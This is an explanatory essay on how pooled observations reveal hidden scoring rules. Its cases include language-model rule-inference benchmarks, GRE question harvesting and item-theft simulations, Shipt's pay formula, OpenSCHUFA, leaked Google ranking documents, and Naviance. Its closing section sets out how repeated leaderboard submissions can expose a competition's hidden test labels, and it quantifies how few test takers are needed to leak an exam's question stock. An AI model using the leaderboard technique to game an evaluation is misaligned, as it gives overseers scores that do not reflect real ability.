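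People who inspected samples of GPT-4o's failures found two common mistakes. The model had proposed a needlessly complicated rule in 17 of 20 failures on programs and had neglected some of the evidence in 16 of 20 failures on equations.

GPT-4o did better when it could also choose its own tests. When Geng and colleagues gave it the records of those tests as ordinary examples, without the reasoning behind them, it did worse than when it had chosen the tests itself. Bayesian inference did not consistently gain from the chosen tests either. Part of the benefit therefore came from making a guess and checking it, as earlier experiments had found with human learners. A pool that hands its records to an outside analyst might lose some of that benefit.

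Language models sometimes rely entirely on prior knowledge. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had models choose experiments on genes and molecules, then replaced the true results with shuffled ones. The models did just as well with the shuffled results, so they can't have been learning from the true ones. Classical statistical methods consistently did better than the models.

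Tests from 2026 use newer models and let them experiment. *DiG-bench* (2026) has 70 games in which players must discover hidden regularities. According to *Schema* (2026), the strongest model won 71.4% of the time overall and 40% on the two hardest of seven levels, while at least one person solved each game on the first attempt. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on puzzles with hidden rules, and the best solved 24% of the levels in a private test set. The strongest models struggled to find the rule, and smaller ones also had trouble applying it. Further training on such puzzles raised a smaller model's score from 2.1 to 5.4 and improved its results on four other discovery tests by an average of 4.1 points. The scores also depended on how the puzzles were displayed and the agents set up, so they are only a rough guide to what these models can infer.

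Software around a model can make up for some of the model's weaknesses. *Schema* describes a system that writes its current guess as a program, revises the program when a result contradicts it, and checks that the new version still fits all the earlier results. In one game about strings of letters, the system found a rule that a simpler setup had missed.

For the twenty-feature lender, such a program could simply compare each of the 1,048,576 lists with 168 answers. That takes about 176 million comparisons, which a laptop can finish in seconds. A language model that is bad at inferring rules from examples can still write this program. With forty features and twice as many answers, the same approach would take about four days at a billion comparisons a second, so a better method would start to matter.

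### When skill can replace numbers

An analyst who can invent test cases may hardly need a pool, since eleven chosen tests can reveal as much about a cut-off as 2,047 passive results. Skill helps much less with passive results. The table assumes that exactly three of the lender's twenty features count, that the lender errs 30% of the time and that everyone applies once a year. Crude sorting needs about 560 answers when three features count, instead of 1,000 when five do, because each feature shifts the results more when fewer count.

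| What the analyst does | Answers needed (about) | Ten applicants | 2,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts applicants by one feature at a time | 560 | 56 years | 3 months |
| Uses all the information in the answers | 168 | 17 years | 1 month |
| Also knows that three features count | 86 | 9 years | 16 days |
| Also settles for two of the three | 50 | 5 years | 9 days |

The last three rows are minimums, so they overstate the benefit of skill. Even so, ten applicants with the best analyst in the table need five years, while 2,000 with the worst need three months. A single applicant whose features never change gains even less from skill, because she can learn at most one bit.

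A lender can count its applicants but usually can't tell how good their analysts are. The legal scholar Peter Swire has proposed a model of when disclosure helps security. One of its variables is how much an attacker learns from each attack. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack argues that this variable is hard to estimate and that defenders who underestimate it make bad decisions, for example by assuming that attackers will need weeks to figure something out. A lender that wants a safe estimate of its secret's lifetime should therefore assume that the pool has an excellent analyst.

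Skill helps least when the parts of a secret are unrelated. If an examiner draws forty questions at random from a large bank, a candidate who remembers ten of them can't work out the other thirty, however clever she is, and has to get them from other candidates.

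## What happened when test takers pooled exam questions?

A stock of exam questions is the simplest secret to recover by pooling, because candidates only have to remember what they saw. The best-documented cases involve the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American graduate schools use to compare applicants. The non-profit Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the exam.

About 420,000 people took the GRE in 1994. Three quarters took it on paper, on one of four dates a year. ETS used different questions on each date, so remembering them didn't help later candidates. The others took a computerised version, which ETS had introduced in November 1993 and offered almost every day. The computer chose each question based on the candidate's earlier answers, which is called adaptive testing. Candidates usually saw different tests, but ETS drew the questions from the same stock for months.

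### The Kaplan trial

Kaplan Educational Centers, then the largest test-preparation company in the United States, heard from clients that people could get lists of questions in advance. To see how easy this was, 20 Kaplan employees took the computerised GRE once each and tried to remember as many questions as they could. Together they recalled 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). Kaplan's GRE director, Jose Ferreira, had not assigned anyone a particular part of the test. He wanted to know what a few people could put together "just by talking to their friends". But the employees were expert test takers, whom Kaplan sent to nine cities, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*.

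Kaplan showed its results to ETS and did not publish the questions. ETS stopped computerised testing for the last week of December and resumed on 3 January, with new procedures meant to show each question to a smaller proportion of candidates. It also cut the weeks of computerised testing by close to 70% for the next six months, as The Dartmouth's *Computerized GRE halted* (1995) reported. ETS then postponed its planned abolition of the paper test from 1997 to 1999. ETS said it wanted to give students more flexibility, while Kaplan attributed the delay to its own trial, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995).

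ETS also sued Kaplan for copying its questions. In a 1998 settlement, Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and stop memorising and reproducing ETS questions (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*).

ETS's president, Nancy Cole, pointed out that Kaplan had a commercial reason to dislike computerised exams, since large classes are harder to fill when testing is daily than when it happens on a few big dates. ETS also had no evidence that any student had cheated in this way, Deseret News reported. But Cole later conceded in a deposition that "one or two good memorizers" could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage, according to *ETS and Test Cheating* by FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests. The same court papers show that, a year before the launch, two ETS test developers feared candidates would each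 memorise part of the stock of questions and combine what they knew.

### How many people does it take?

Suppose each person brings back a random share $s$ of the stock. One person misses any given question with probability $1-s$, and $n$ people all miss it with probability $(1-s)^n$. On average, the group therefore recovers a share

$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

Kaplan's 20 employees recovered about 75% of the questions. If each person independently recovered a share $s$, then $(1-s)^{20} = 0.25$, which gives $s \approx 6.7\%$. At that rate, every ten additional people halve the share of questions still missing.

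| People | Share of the stock recovered (about) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 43 | 95% |
| 66 | 99% |

The last few questions are hard to collect, but candidates can gain a lot without them. *Test Coaching on Assessments of Cognitive Constructs* (Do, 2010) reviews simulations by Stocking, Ward and Potenza in which every candidate correctly answered any leaked question. Scores rose only a little when 10% of the stock of questions had leaked, but at 20% the rise could be large enough to matter in practice. If the same 20% threshold applied to the GRE, four people with average recall could have collected enough questions to reach it, perhaps on the first day that ETS used a new stock. This fits Cole's remark about one or two good memorisers.

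The fitted 6.7% is approximate. Using 70% or 80% instead of the midpoint changes the number of people needed for 95% to about 50 or 37. The number of employees is also uncertain. Motz (1997), the judge in the lawsuit, counted 22 in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* and said they took the test in the second half of 1994. According to FairTest, ETS changed to a second stock after September of that year. If some of the employees took the test before the change, fewer than 22 people sampled the second stock, and each must have brought back more of it.

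Assuming random sampling is a bigger simplification, because an adaptive test uses some questions far more often than others. Suppose half of the stock appears three times as often as the other half, and 20 people again recover 75% overall, with about 93% of the common questions but only 57% of the rare ones. Reaching 95% of the stock then takes about 55 people instead of 43. But a later candidate also gets mostly common questions, so the 20 people's notes cover 84% of that candidate's test, even though they contain only 75% of the stock.

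Adaptive tests also give similar questions to people of similar ability. Expert test takers answer most questions correctly, so the computer gives them hard ones. Their notes would therefore probably help a strong candidate more than a weak one.

People don't remember questions at random either, and if everyone remembers the same striking ones, extra people add less than the formula predicts. A group can avoid some of this overlap by giving its members different parts of the test to memorise, and Ferreira said Kaplan could have been more efficient by telling people to memorise ten questions. If no two people reported the same question, fifteen people who each reported 6.7% of the stock could cover all of it.

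Finally, the formula treats each question as either known or unknown, but people often remember only part of a question. FairTest says that Kaplan showed ETS portions of 200 questions. If those 200 were the 70% to 80% of the stock, the stock held 250 to 290 questions, and each employee brought back at least part of seventeen to nineteen of them. Shared answers can also be wrong, as Do points out, and may then lower the score of someone who trusts them.

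### What the next candidate will recognise

A candidate who reads other people's notes cares how many of the noted questions will appear on her own test. Test specialists, who call questions items, measure this in two ways. *Investigating the relationship between item exposure and test overlap* (2010) defines item sharing as the number of questions that everyone in a group has in common, and item pooling as the number of questions on one candidate's test that at least one member of a group has seen.

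Chang and Zhang (2002), in *Hypergeometric Family and Item Overlap Rates in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, proved that if a fixed-length test uses every question equally often, the number of overlapping questions among randomly chosen candidates follows the hypergeometric family of distributions. The simplest member of the family describes how many marked cards turn up in a hand dealt from a pack. If an earlier candidate saw 40 questions from a stock of 400, those are the marked cards, and a new candidate's 40 questions will include four of them on average.

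With more candidates, sharing and pooling move in opposite directions. Three candidates have an average of only 0.4 questions common to all of them, but 7.6 of the third candidate's questions will have appeared on at least one of the first two tests. For a test of $k$ questions from a stock of $M$, the expected overlap with $n$ earlier candidates is

$$k\left[1-\left(1-\frac{k}{M}\right)^n\right].$$

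This is the recovery formula multiplied by the length of the test, with $s = k/M$. It assumes that earlier candidates remember every question they saw. If each remembers only ten random questions out of 40, $s$ falls from 10% to 2.5%.

| Earlier candidates | Known questions out of 40, perfect memory | Known questions out of 40, ten remembered each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 26 | 9 |
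| 20 | 35 | 16 |
| 100 | 40 | 37 |

Chang and Zhang suggest using such expected values as benchmarks for real exams. An adaptive exam will normally do worse. Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, show how much worse for pairs of candidates. If a question appears on a share $r$ of all tests, two candidates both get it with probability of about $r^2$. Adding this up over the whole stock and dividing by the length of the test gives the average overlap between two tests,

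$$\bar r + \frac{S^2}{\bar r},$$

where $\bar r = k/M$ is the average of $r$ and $S^2$ is its variance. The second term is zero only when every question appears equally often.

Chen and colleagues describe a simulated maths exam that drew 20 questions from a stock of 360. Using every question equally often would have produced an overlap of 5.6% between tests. An adaptive algorithm that always preferred the most informative question produced about 30%. Adding a rule that aimed to keep any question from appearing on more than 20% of tests, and another to balance the topics, brought the overlap below 10%. In another simulation they discuss, doubling the stock from 360 to 720 questions reduced the overlap only from 37% to 34%, because the algorithm mostly kept choosing the same questions. An examiner who judges by the size of the stock may therefore greatly overestimate how long it will stay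 secret. Cole said in her deposition that the high overlap between the Kaplan employees' tests was one of her two main concerns.

### Organised theft

Kaplan's employees were collecting questions to make a point, but a business that sells questions would want them as early as possible, because every later candidate is a potential customer. In *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006) compared three ways of choosing questions. They found that theft could do very severe damage, especially when the thieves took the test soon after a stock of questions came into use. The most vulnerable method picked the most informative question, subject to a limit on how often each question could appear. Such a limit slows the thieves down, but they and their customers still tend to get the same questions. Yi, Zhang and Chang (2008) is a follow-up simulation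 study with the same main title.

Liu, Han and Li (2019), in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, built on that work. They point out that Yi and colleagues assumed everyone would answer a stolen question correctly from the moment of the theft, and they let the news spread gradually instead. Their simulated exam had 400 questions, of which each candidate answered 40, and no question could appear on more than 20% of tests. Five hundred people took the exam every day for 30 days. Twenty thieves took it during the first four days, and each remembered ten questions at random. After a theft, the probability that a new candidate knew the answer was

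$$1-e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $t$ is the number of days since the theft and $\lambda$ sets the speed. At the slowest speed they tried, half of new candidates knew a stolen answer after 14 days, and at the fastest after about half a day.

Liu and colleagues then tried to detect the stolen questions by looking for a fall in the daily share of wrong answers. They caught 94% of the stolen questions at the slowest speed and about 99% or more at the others, while wrongly flagging 4% to 8% of the questions that had not been stolen. But detection took, on average, 17 days at the slowest speed and three to eleven days at the others. By then, a new candidate had at least a 58% chance of knowing the answer, and at the fastest speed almost everyone knew it.

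Throwing out the answers to suspect questions made the scores more accurate, but in the worst case it left only 22 usable questions out of 40. The random formula predicts about 24, since twenty people who each remember ten questions out of 400 recover 40% of the stock. The simulation probably left slightly fewer because the thieves and the later candidates got the same popular questions, and the method also threw out some questions that nobody had stolen.

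Liu and colleagues also simulated 20 ordinary candidates who shared ten questions each, at random times during the first 25 days. This left about four more usable questions. The sharers revealed as much as the thieves, but many did so later, when fewer people still had to take the exam. A question leaked on day 4 can help 13,000 candidates before the stock changes, compared with only 2,500 for one leaked on day 25.

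### The GRE in East Asia

On 6 August 2002, ETS announced that it would suspend the computerised GRE in China, Taiwan and South Korea from 1 October. *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002), a notice on the website of CERNET, China's education network, reproduces the announcement. ETS had found websites in China and Korea where test takers posted questions and answers they had memorised from the live exam. Candidates in these places would instead take a paper-based exam on one of two dates, and ETS would retire each version after use.

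The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* reported that average verbal scores had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. About 55,000 people a year took the GRE in the affected places, and ETS did not know how many had used the websites. If those who used them in China would otherwise have scored 450, they could gain at most 350 points each, so at least 29% of Chinese candidates must have used the websites to produce the whole rise.

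Many Chinese students objected to the suspicion. "Most people study for themselves", one graduate told the South China Morning Post (*Students angry at US test changes*), adding that the percentage of cheats was not especially big. That could be true even at 29%, but only if nearly all the cheats got close to full marks.

ETS had several reasons to blame the websites. It checked more than 40 countries and found a significant rise in scores only where candidates could easily read the sites. Government Technology reported that scores had risen sharply on the verbal part of the exam but not on the quantitative or analytical parts. Graduate schools had also complained that some applicants' English was much worse than their scores suggested.

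The complaints are the weakest of these reasons. A graduate adviser at the University of Texas told CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters* that such a student turned up "every year", which suggests that the mismatch began before the rise. The other two reasons are harder to dismiss, though a new fashion for cramming vocabulary in the same countries could have produced a similar pattern. The paper exams were a good test of this because their questions were new to everybody, so the rise should have lasted only if it came from larger vocabularies rather than memorised questions. When newspapers reported the suspension, nobody had yet taken those exams. The websites clearly had live questions and probably explain most of the rise, but we can't tell from the reports exactly how much.

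Times Higher Education reported that ETS later planned a new GRE that would use each question only once and start at the same time worldwide. According to Do, ETS eventually abandoned the plan.

### How fast do questions spread?

ETS would not reveal when the answers first appeared online or when it noticed scores rising, so how long the questions stayed secret in the 2002 case can only be estimated roughly, using the recovery formula. Suppose that 1% of the 55,000 annual candidates, or 550 people a year, each posted what they remembered. If the stock was as easy to recover as in the 1994 Kaplan case, 43 posts would reveal 95% of the questions, which would take about four weeks. A stock ten times as large would last about ten months. ETS had added protection since 1994, including dividing its questions into several separate stocks. *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple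 Item Pools* (Zhang and Chang, 2005) analyses this defence.

Few studies have measured how quickly pooling reveals an exam's questions, and in 2010 Do described empirical research on item sharing as almost non-existent. One exception is a 2004 study by Smith of websites that collect questions from professional certification exams. Most of the question bank Smith examined was online after about eight months, and the posted questions were surprisingly accurate. Users of such sites can vote on the best answer to each question and give reasons, which may correct some of the errors in what individual test takers report.

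Smaller groups can share questions without a public website. Do describes dental students in New Jersey who told classmates which questions to memorise, collected those questions through e-mail accounts under false names, and planned to pass the compiled exams to the following year's class. In Do's own experiment, casual sharing raised scores on an employment test by a small to moderate amount.

Liu and colleagues looked for faster leaks in a large adaptive exam that changed its question pool every ten days. They analysed about ten days of answers to 2,905 questions and flagged 32 as possibly compromised. Wrong answers fell gradually on 14 of these, as they would after a slow leak, and abruptly on four, as they would after a fast one. But a method with a 5% false-alarm rate should flag about 145 questions even if none has leaked. The actual rate must have been lower in this exam, perhaps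 because ten days is a short time to fit a trend, but some or all of the 32 could still be false alarms.

For another eight of the flagged questions, the share of wrong answers fell and then rose again. Liu and colleagues suggest that some cheats wait until the first questions from a new stock have reached them, then take the exam before the stock changes again.

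## How much of a hidden scoring rule have workers, borrowers and website owners recovered?

Delivery workers, borrowers and website owners have to infer a hidden rule from its results, such as a payment, a credit score or a search ranking, whereas exam candidates can memorise the secret questions themselves. The groups that pooled results to study the delivery company Shipt, the credit agency Schufa and Google did not recover a complete rule, but some learned enough for their purposes.

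People who want to game a scoring rule need different knowledge from people who want to contest it. To game a credit score, a borrower needs to know one feature she can change and how changing it affects the score. She doesn't have to convince anybody else. Someone who contests a score by complaining, striking or suing needs evidence that outsiders will accept, but that evidence can concern features nobody can change. For example, a borrower can't make herself older to avoid a penalty for being young, but evidence of that penalty may be what a discrimination complaint requires.

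### Shipt's delivery pay

Shipt is an American grocery delivery company that belongs to the retailer Target. Until 2020 it paid its workers by a published formula, before tips:

$$\text{pay} = \$5 + 0.075 \times \text{order total}.$$

In early 2020 Shipt began moving workers to a new pay formula, which the workers called V2. Shipt said that V2 depended on things like the order amount, miles driven and time spent in the shop, but didn't say how. Many workers thought they were earning less.

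Shipt workers began by sending screenshots of their pay histories to organisers, who typed the figures into a spreadsheet. Dan Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT, then built a chatbot that could read screenshots sent by text message. The pool grew to 6,503 pay records from 213 workers, according to *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (Coworker.org, 2020). *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) counts 5,684 orders from 201 workers. Removing suspect readings and workers with fewer than ten orders left 5,271 orders from 140 workers. Nearly half of the workers sent everything in a single day, and the average worker's records went back 45 days, so the pool had past pay data to analyse almost immediately.

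Calacci and Pentland compared each payment with what the old formula would have paid. They found 2,152 orders that matched and labelled the other 3,119 as V2. One V2 order came to $187.55. The old formula would have paid $5 plus $14.07, or $19.07, but the worker received $14.00, which is $5.07 less.

V2 paid the average worker 57 cents more per order than the old formula would have. But 41% of the workers earned less, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same workers tended to lose out week after week. As Coworker.org pointed out, if V2 had merely estimated effort badly and made random mistakes, the losses would have been spread evenly.

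Any worker could have done this subtraction alone, with a few screenshots and a calculator. But workers needed the pooled data to find out how many others had lost pay and when Shipt had switched them over. Some were already on V2 in February, while others still had old-formula orders in mid-October. Shipt had said that average pay would stay about the same or rise slightly. The pooled data showed that this was true of the average, but that 41% of the workers had lost pay.

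The comparison shows how much each payment changed but not what caused the change. Calacci and Pentland say reverse engineering V2 was beyond the scope of their study. They found no connection between workers' losses and the states they worked in, which was the only other thing they knew about each worker. Hourly pay did not follow state minimum wages either, which hints that V2 does not use them.

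The pool had thousands of orders, and more screenshots would not have helped much. The screenshots showed each order's total, pay, tip and delivery time, but not the miles driven or the minutes in the shop. Two orders with the same total could therefore pay different amounts for reasons nobody in the pool could see. If V2 was a base amount plus a weighted sum of the order total, miles and minutes, four sufficiently varied orders with all three figures would have been enough to work out the base and the weights, because workers see their pay to the cent.

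V2 may also have changed while workers were collecting data. Coworker.org reported that the average V2 payment had fallen by about 15% since Shipt moved everybody to it, and that in the most recent week 60% of workers had earned less than under the old formula. Shipt could have adjusted the formula or offered fewer bonuses. A change in the mix of orders might also explain part of the fall.

The 140 workers were less than 0.1% of the roughly 200,000 whom Shipt contracted. A random sample of 140 would still estimate the share who lost pay to within about eight percentage points. Recruitment is a bigger problem than sample size, because organisers advertised the chatbot in worker forums during a campaign about pay, and workers who suspected a cut had more reason to respond. The true share across Shipt may well be lower than 41%, though the figures for individual workers don't depend on who else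 took part.

Workers used the results to contest the rule. They announced they would refuse orders for three days from 17 October 2020 and demanded a return to a transparent pay structure. V2's exact weights would have added little to that demand, but would have been more useful to a worker trying to pick out the best-paid orders.

### Donated credit reports

Banks, phone companies and online shops use scores from Schufa, Germany's best-known credit agency, to decide who gets credit. In 2018 the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, two groups that campaign for more transparency, launched OpenSCHUFA, a project that asked people to donate their Schufa reports so that analysts could reverse-engineer the score. According to the launch page, AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA*, donors could also give their age, sex, income and postcode, and say how often they had moved or missed a payment.

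The Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) reported that the campaign led to more than 30,000 requests to Schufa for personal data, but that only a little over 3,000 people passed on their reports. Journalists at Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed roughly 2,000 of these, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, although the title of Spiegel's own article on its method mentions 2,800.

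The analysts found that some people with no record of unpaid debts had poor scores, and that Schufa held at most three pieces of information on almost a quarter of donors. They also found that Schufa kept older versions of its scores in use, and that two versions of the same score could differ by up to 10% for one person. Age, sex and frequent moves seemed to affect the score, but the analysts could not tell how much each one counted or whether Schufa used it directly.

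*Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018), in the banking journal *bank und markt*, concluded that "the formula is not cracked" and blamed the size of the sample. Schufa put the sample at 0.0042% of the 67.5 million people on its files, or about 2,800. The percentage is a poor argument because the number of reports matters, not their share of the population, and 2,800 wasn't obviously too few. Because Schufa gave scores to two decimal places, a hundred reports might have been enough if the analysts had known every feature behind a single weighted score.

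Donors answered the questions voluntarily, so nobody could be sure the data included every feature that Schufa used. The journalists also had to turn the donors' scans and photographs into usable data. Schufa had separate scores for different industries, each in several versions, so the donated reports reflected many scoring rules.

The donors had also selected themselves, and the organisers conceded that they came mainly from certain social milieus. *bank und markt* suspected that people with mediocre scores were the keenest to take part. Such self-selection can create a pattern that the formula doesn't contain. Suppose half of young people and half of older people have low scores, so that age makes no difference. If 10% of the young people with low scores donate their reports, and 5% of everyone else does, two thirds of the young donors will have low scores but only half of the older ones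 will. An analyst would conclude that Schufa penalises people for being young. More donations of the same kind would make this false conclusion look more certain.

The organisers had planned to correct the imbalance by appealing to groups missing from the data. But once new European data protection rules began to apply in May 2018, Schufa gave people much less information, and the project could not use later reports.

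Self-selection affects some of the findings less. A single report with a poor score and no unpaid debts proves that such cases exist, whoever donated it, but the data can't show how common they are. The comparison between score versions also holds, because it concerns the same person. A credit score is a prediction, so bad scores for people without debts or defaults don't show that the scoring procedure is "broken", as the Open Knowledge Foundation claimed. *bank und markt* replied that young men do get into excessive debt more often than other groups, so a score that left this out would predict less well. The donors' data can't settle whether a lender should be allowed to use such a pattern.

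*MA Social bias in scoring*, a master's thesis by waackph, later analyzed the same data more carefully. It matched donors who were similar in other respects and used two statistical methods to estimate how age, sex and region affected Schufa's scores for banks and mail-order companies. It found strong evidence that older donors had better scores. Women scored slightly better than men in the first two versions, but the difference practically vanished in the third. There was no clear difference between east and west. The two methods gave conflicting results on whether age mattered more or less in the newest version of the bank score, so the analysis recovered the direction of age's effect but not its size. Matching also can't fully remove the bias from who chose to donate.

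Schufa had defended its secrecy partly by pointing to the risk of manipulation, and in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had upheld its right to keep the formula secret. OpenSCHUFA's main finding would not have helped a manipulator much, because borrowers cannot change their age, though they could perhaps delay moving house.

In March 2026 Schufa introduced a new score that consumers can calculate for themselves (Fiedler 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). According to Schufa, the score runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria. Borrowers no longer have to infer the rule, but because the model is new, it can't be used to check whether the OpenSCHUFA analysts were right about the old one.

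People still had trouble understanding their scores. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), collected cases from advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people's scores had dropped sharply when the system changed, although neither their finances nor their payment habits had, and Schufa did not always give them concrete reasons when they asked. Part of the trouble may be that explaining a change requires both rules. Shipt's workers knew the old formula but not the new one, whereas Schufa's customers can now look up the new one but never saw the old. (These are complaints that people brought to an advice centre, so they don't show how common the problem is.)

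A similar project in Austria was designed from the start to contest a score. The privacy organisation noyb (2025) gathered 2,440 people's requests to the credit agency CRIF for their data. The data showed more than 40,000 queries by about 550 companies between 2018 and 2025, and CRIF passed on a score in 28,392 of them. That is about twelve scores per person. Because scores for the same person have a lot in common, they provide less information than 28,392 independent observations would.

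*Over 40,000 CRIF queries* announced that noyb planned to have a professor of financial mathematics compare the scores with people's actual finances, rather than look for the formula. If the two were unrelated, the score would be unreliable whatever formula produced it. Before the results were in, noyb, a likely plaintiff, said that early signs suggested this was the case and that it would decide about a class action after the full analysis.

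### What website owners had worked out about Google

Website owners have pooled what they know about Google for more than two decades, in forums, at conferences and through consultants. Their trade, search engine optimisation (SEO), is worth about $74 billion, according to an article in ProMarket by Utsav Gandhi. Nobody seems to have counted the observations behind its theories. Some of its knowledge came from Google's published advice rather than from inference. Google told website developers, for example, that it would rank pages designed for mobile phones highly.

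One long-standing theory held that Google ranks a page higher when people click on it and stay there. Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the SEO company Moz, tested this in several experiments between 2013 and 2015. Google repeatedly denied using clicks this way. Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* recalls that another marketer, Mike Grehan, had argued for 20 years that ranking depends on a page's content, the links to it and how people use it. An internal Google slide from the antitrust trial lists the same three "pillars".

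Outsiders can rarely check such theories against the hidden system, but in this case they got two chances. In 2023 Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, testified in the US government's antitrust case that a system called Navboost, which dates from around 2005, helps to rank web results. Between March and May 2024, more than 2,500 pages of internal documentation were accessible on the code-sharing site GitHub, apparently by accident. They listed 14,014 attributes, or kinds of data that Google's search systems can store. Fishkin published the first account in SparkToro's *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (2024). Google confirmed the documents were genuine but said some might be outdated or incomplete.

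The government's exhibits later added notes from calls with two Google employees, Nayak and the engineer Hyung-Jin Kim. The table compares four theories that Google had denied with the leak and the notes.

| Theory | Leaked documentation | Notes from the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks affect ranking | Attributes for good, bad and longest clicks | Clicks are one of three fundamental signals, and Navboost uses 13 months of them |
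| It counts against a page if people quickly return to the results | Attributes that seem to measure the length of clicks | The click signal "historically" measured how long people stayed |
| Google uses data from its Chrome browser | Measures based on page views in Chrome | A popularity signal uses Chrome data |
| Google holds new websites back | An attribute called hostAge | Not mentioned |

The evidence on clicks is strong because it comes from sworn testimony as well as documents. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* notes that Google had also outright denied the theory about quick returns. The evidence about new websites is much weaker, because an attribute shows only that Google could record a site's age, not that it used the age for ranking. Fishkin warned readers against treating any single attribute as proof, since Google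 might have retired it, used it only for tests or never used it.

The leak was also an easy test for the SEO community to pass, because almost any theory about what Google measures will resemble at least one of 14,014 attributes, and people tend to remember what they got right. A fair test would start from a list of everything the community believed in, say, 2020, and count the failures too, but no such list exists. According to Gandhi, the leak also contained items that experts hadn't known Google could track.

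Even the successful theories were about which signals count, not how much they count. Gandhi compares the leak to a list of ingredients without the recipe. The notes in US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describe the general form of the recipe. Google has more than 100 raw signals and combines their logarithms into a smaller number of top-level signals, roughly

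$$S = w_1\log x_1 + w_2\log x_2 + \cdots,$$

where each $x$ is a raw signal and each $w$ is a weight. The logarithm means that each further gain takes more effort. If one of the signals were the number of links to a page, going from 100 links to 1,000 would add only as much as going from 10 to 100. Nayak also said that Google designs its signals so that the effect of each on ranking always runs in the same direction. A website owner who finds out by experiment that more of something helps can therefore keep adding it without knowing any of the weights.

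Nayak also wrote in the notes that a few hundred pairs of queries and results would be enough to approximate certain signals. Like Kim, Nayak had a reason to make copying sound easy. A competitor can also train a model to imitate Google's rankings without understanding them, but a website owner needs to know what to change.

Some people gamed Google long before the leak, and they needed to know very little of its scoring rule. Nayak recalled that Google had judged a page's quality partly by how many others linked to it, and that advertisers had created huge websites full of useless content to get into the search results. These "content farms" paid students 50 cents an article for thousands of articles on each topic, according to Kim's notes in the U.S. Department of Justice exhibit. Their method made money for a while without a representative sample or an estimate of any weight. Google then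 set up a team to measure page quality.

Contesting a ranking is harder. HouseFresh, a website that reviews air purifiers, went from about 4,000 visitors a day in October 2023 to 200 a day in 2024 after a series of Google updates. It complained publicly that Google was rewarding big media companies that had less expertise. HouseFresh couldn't prove this from the leaked list of attributes, which doesn't show why one page fell below another.

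### College applicants who can see earlier results

In American college admissions, a company pools the results for applicants. Naviance, an online planning tool, is available to more than 40% of US high school students. A student who looks up a college sees a chart of earlier applicants from the same high school. It shows their grades, their scores on the SAT admissions test and whether the college accepted them, and it marks the student's own position. Each student can therefore see dozens of past results, or sometimes only a handful, without asking anybody.

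Naviance shows a college's chart only if enough earlier students have applied there. In *Personalized Information and College Choices*, Christine Mulhern (2020) used this threshold to measure the chart's effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a threshold with cases just below it. A college with barely enough past applicants for a chart should otherwise be much like one with slightly too few, so a difference in later applications probably comes from the chart.

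Students were more likely to apply to a college when charts showed them how schoolmates had fared there. Mulhern (2021), in *Changing College Choices with Personalized Admissions Information at Scale*, found that the charts also changed where students enrolled, and that they had the largest effect when admission looked likely. Charts that made admission look unlikely put students off selective colleges. The study did not measure whether students had understood the colleges' criteria correctly.

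Students may often have misunderstood the admissions charts, which include lines for the average grades and SAT score of accepted students. The conference paper *How Student Misinterpretation of College Admissions Data Reduces College Aspirations* points out that about half of accepted students fall below these lines. Suppose a college takes everyone with an SAT score above 1,200, and the students it accepts average 1,330. A student with 1,280 would get in, but might see the line at 1,330 and not apply. The individual results on the same chart would correct the mistake, since they include people who got in with lower scores. Even a careful reader can't see essays, recommendations or anything else the chart leaves out.

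Mulhern's students used the information to choose which colleges to apply to. They did not game or contest the colleges' criteria, and they did not have to change their own records. A college loses nothing if the students who don't apply would have been rejected anyway, but it loses good applicants if those students have misread the chart.

Students' choices also affect what later students can learn. When students avoid a college because its chart looks discouraging, the chart gains few new results, so an outdated impression can last for years. A college with too few applicants for a chart may stay that way, because students are less likely to apply where they see no results.

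## What happens when the measured parties are AI systems?

Developers compare AI systems on shared test sets, and the people who run the tests often keep the right answers secret. On Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, contestants can download the test questions but not the answers, which are called labels. They submit their predictions, and the site shows them a score, such as the share they got right. The labels are the secret criterion behind every score. Unlike a loan applicant, who can't change most of her features, a contestant can submit any list of answers, so she can choose all her observations.

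### What a score reveals about the labels

Suppose a competition has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. A contestant submits a list of guesses, changes one answer and submits again. Her score moves up or down by 0.1 percentage points, so she learns that label. If she repeats this for each label, she knows them all after 1,001 submissions, without building a model. Rounding scores to whole percentages would hide most of these changes.

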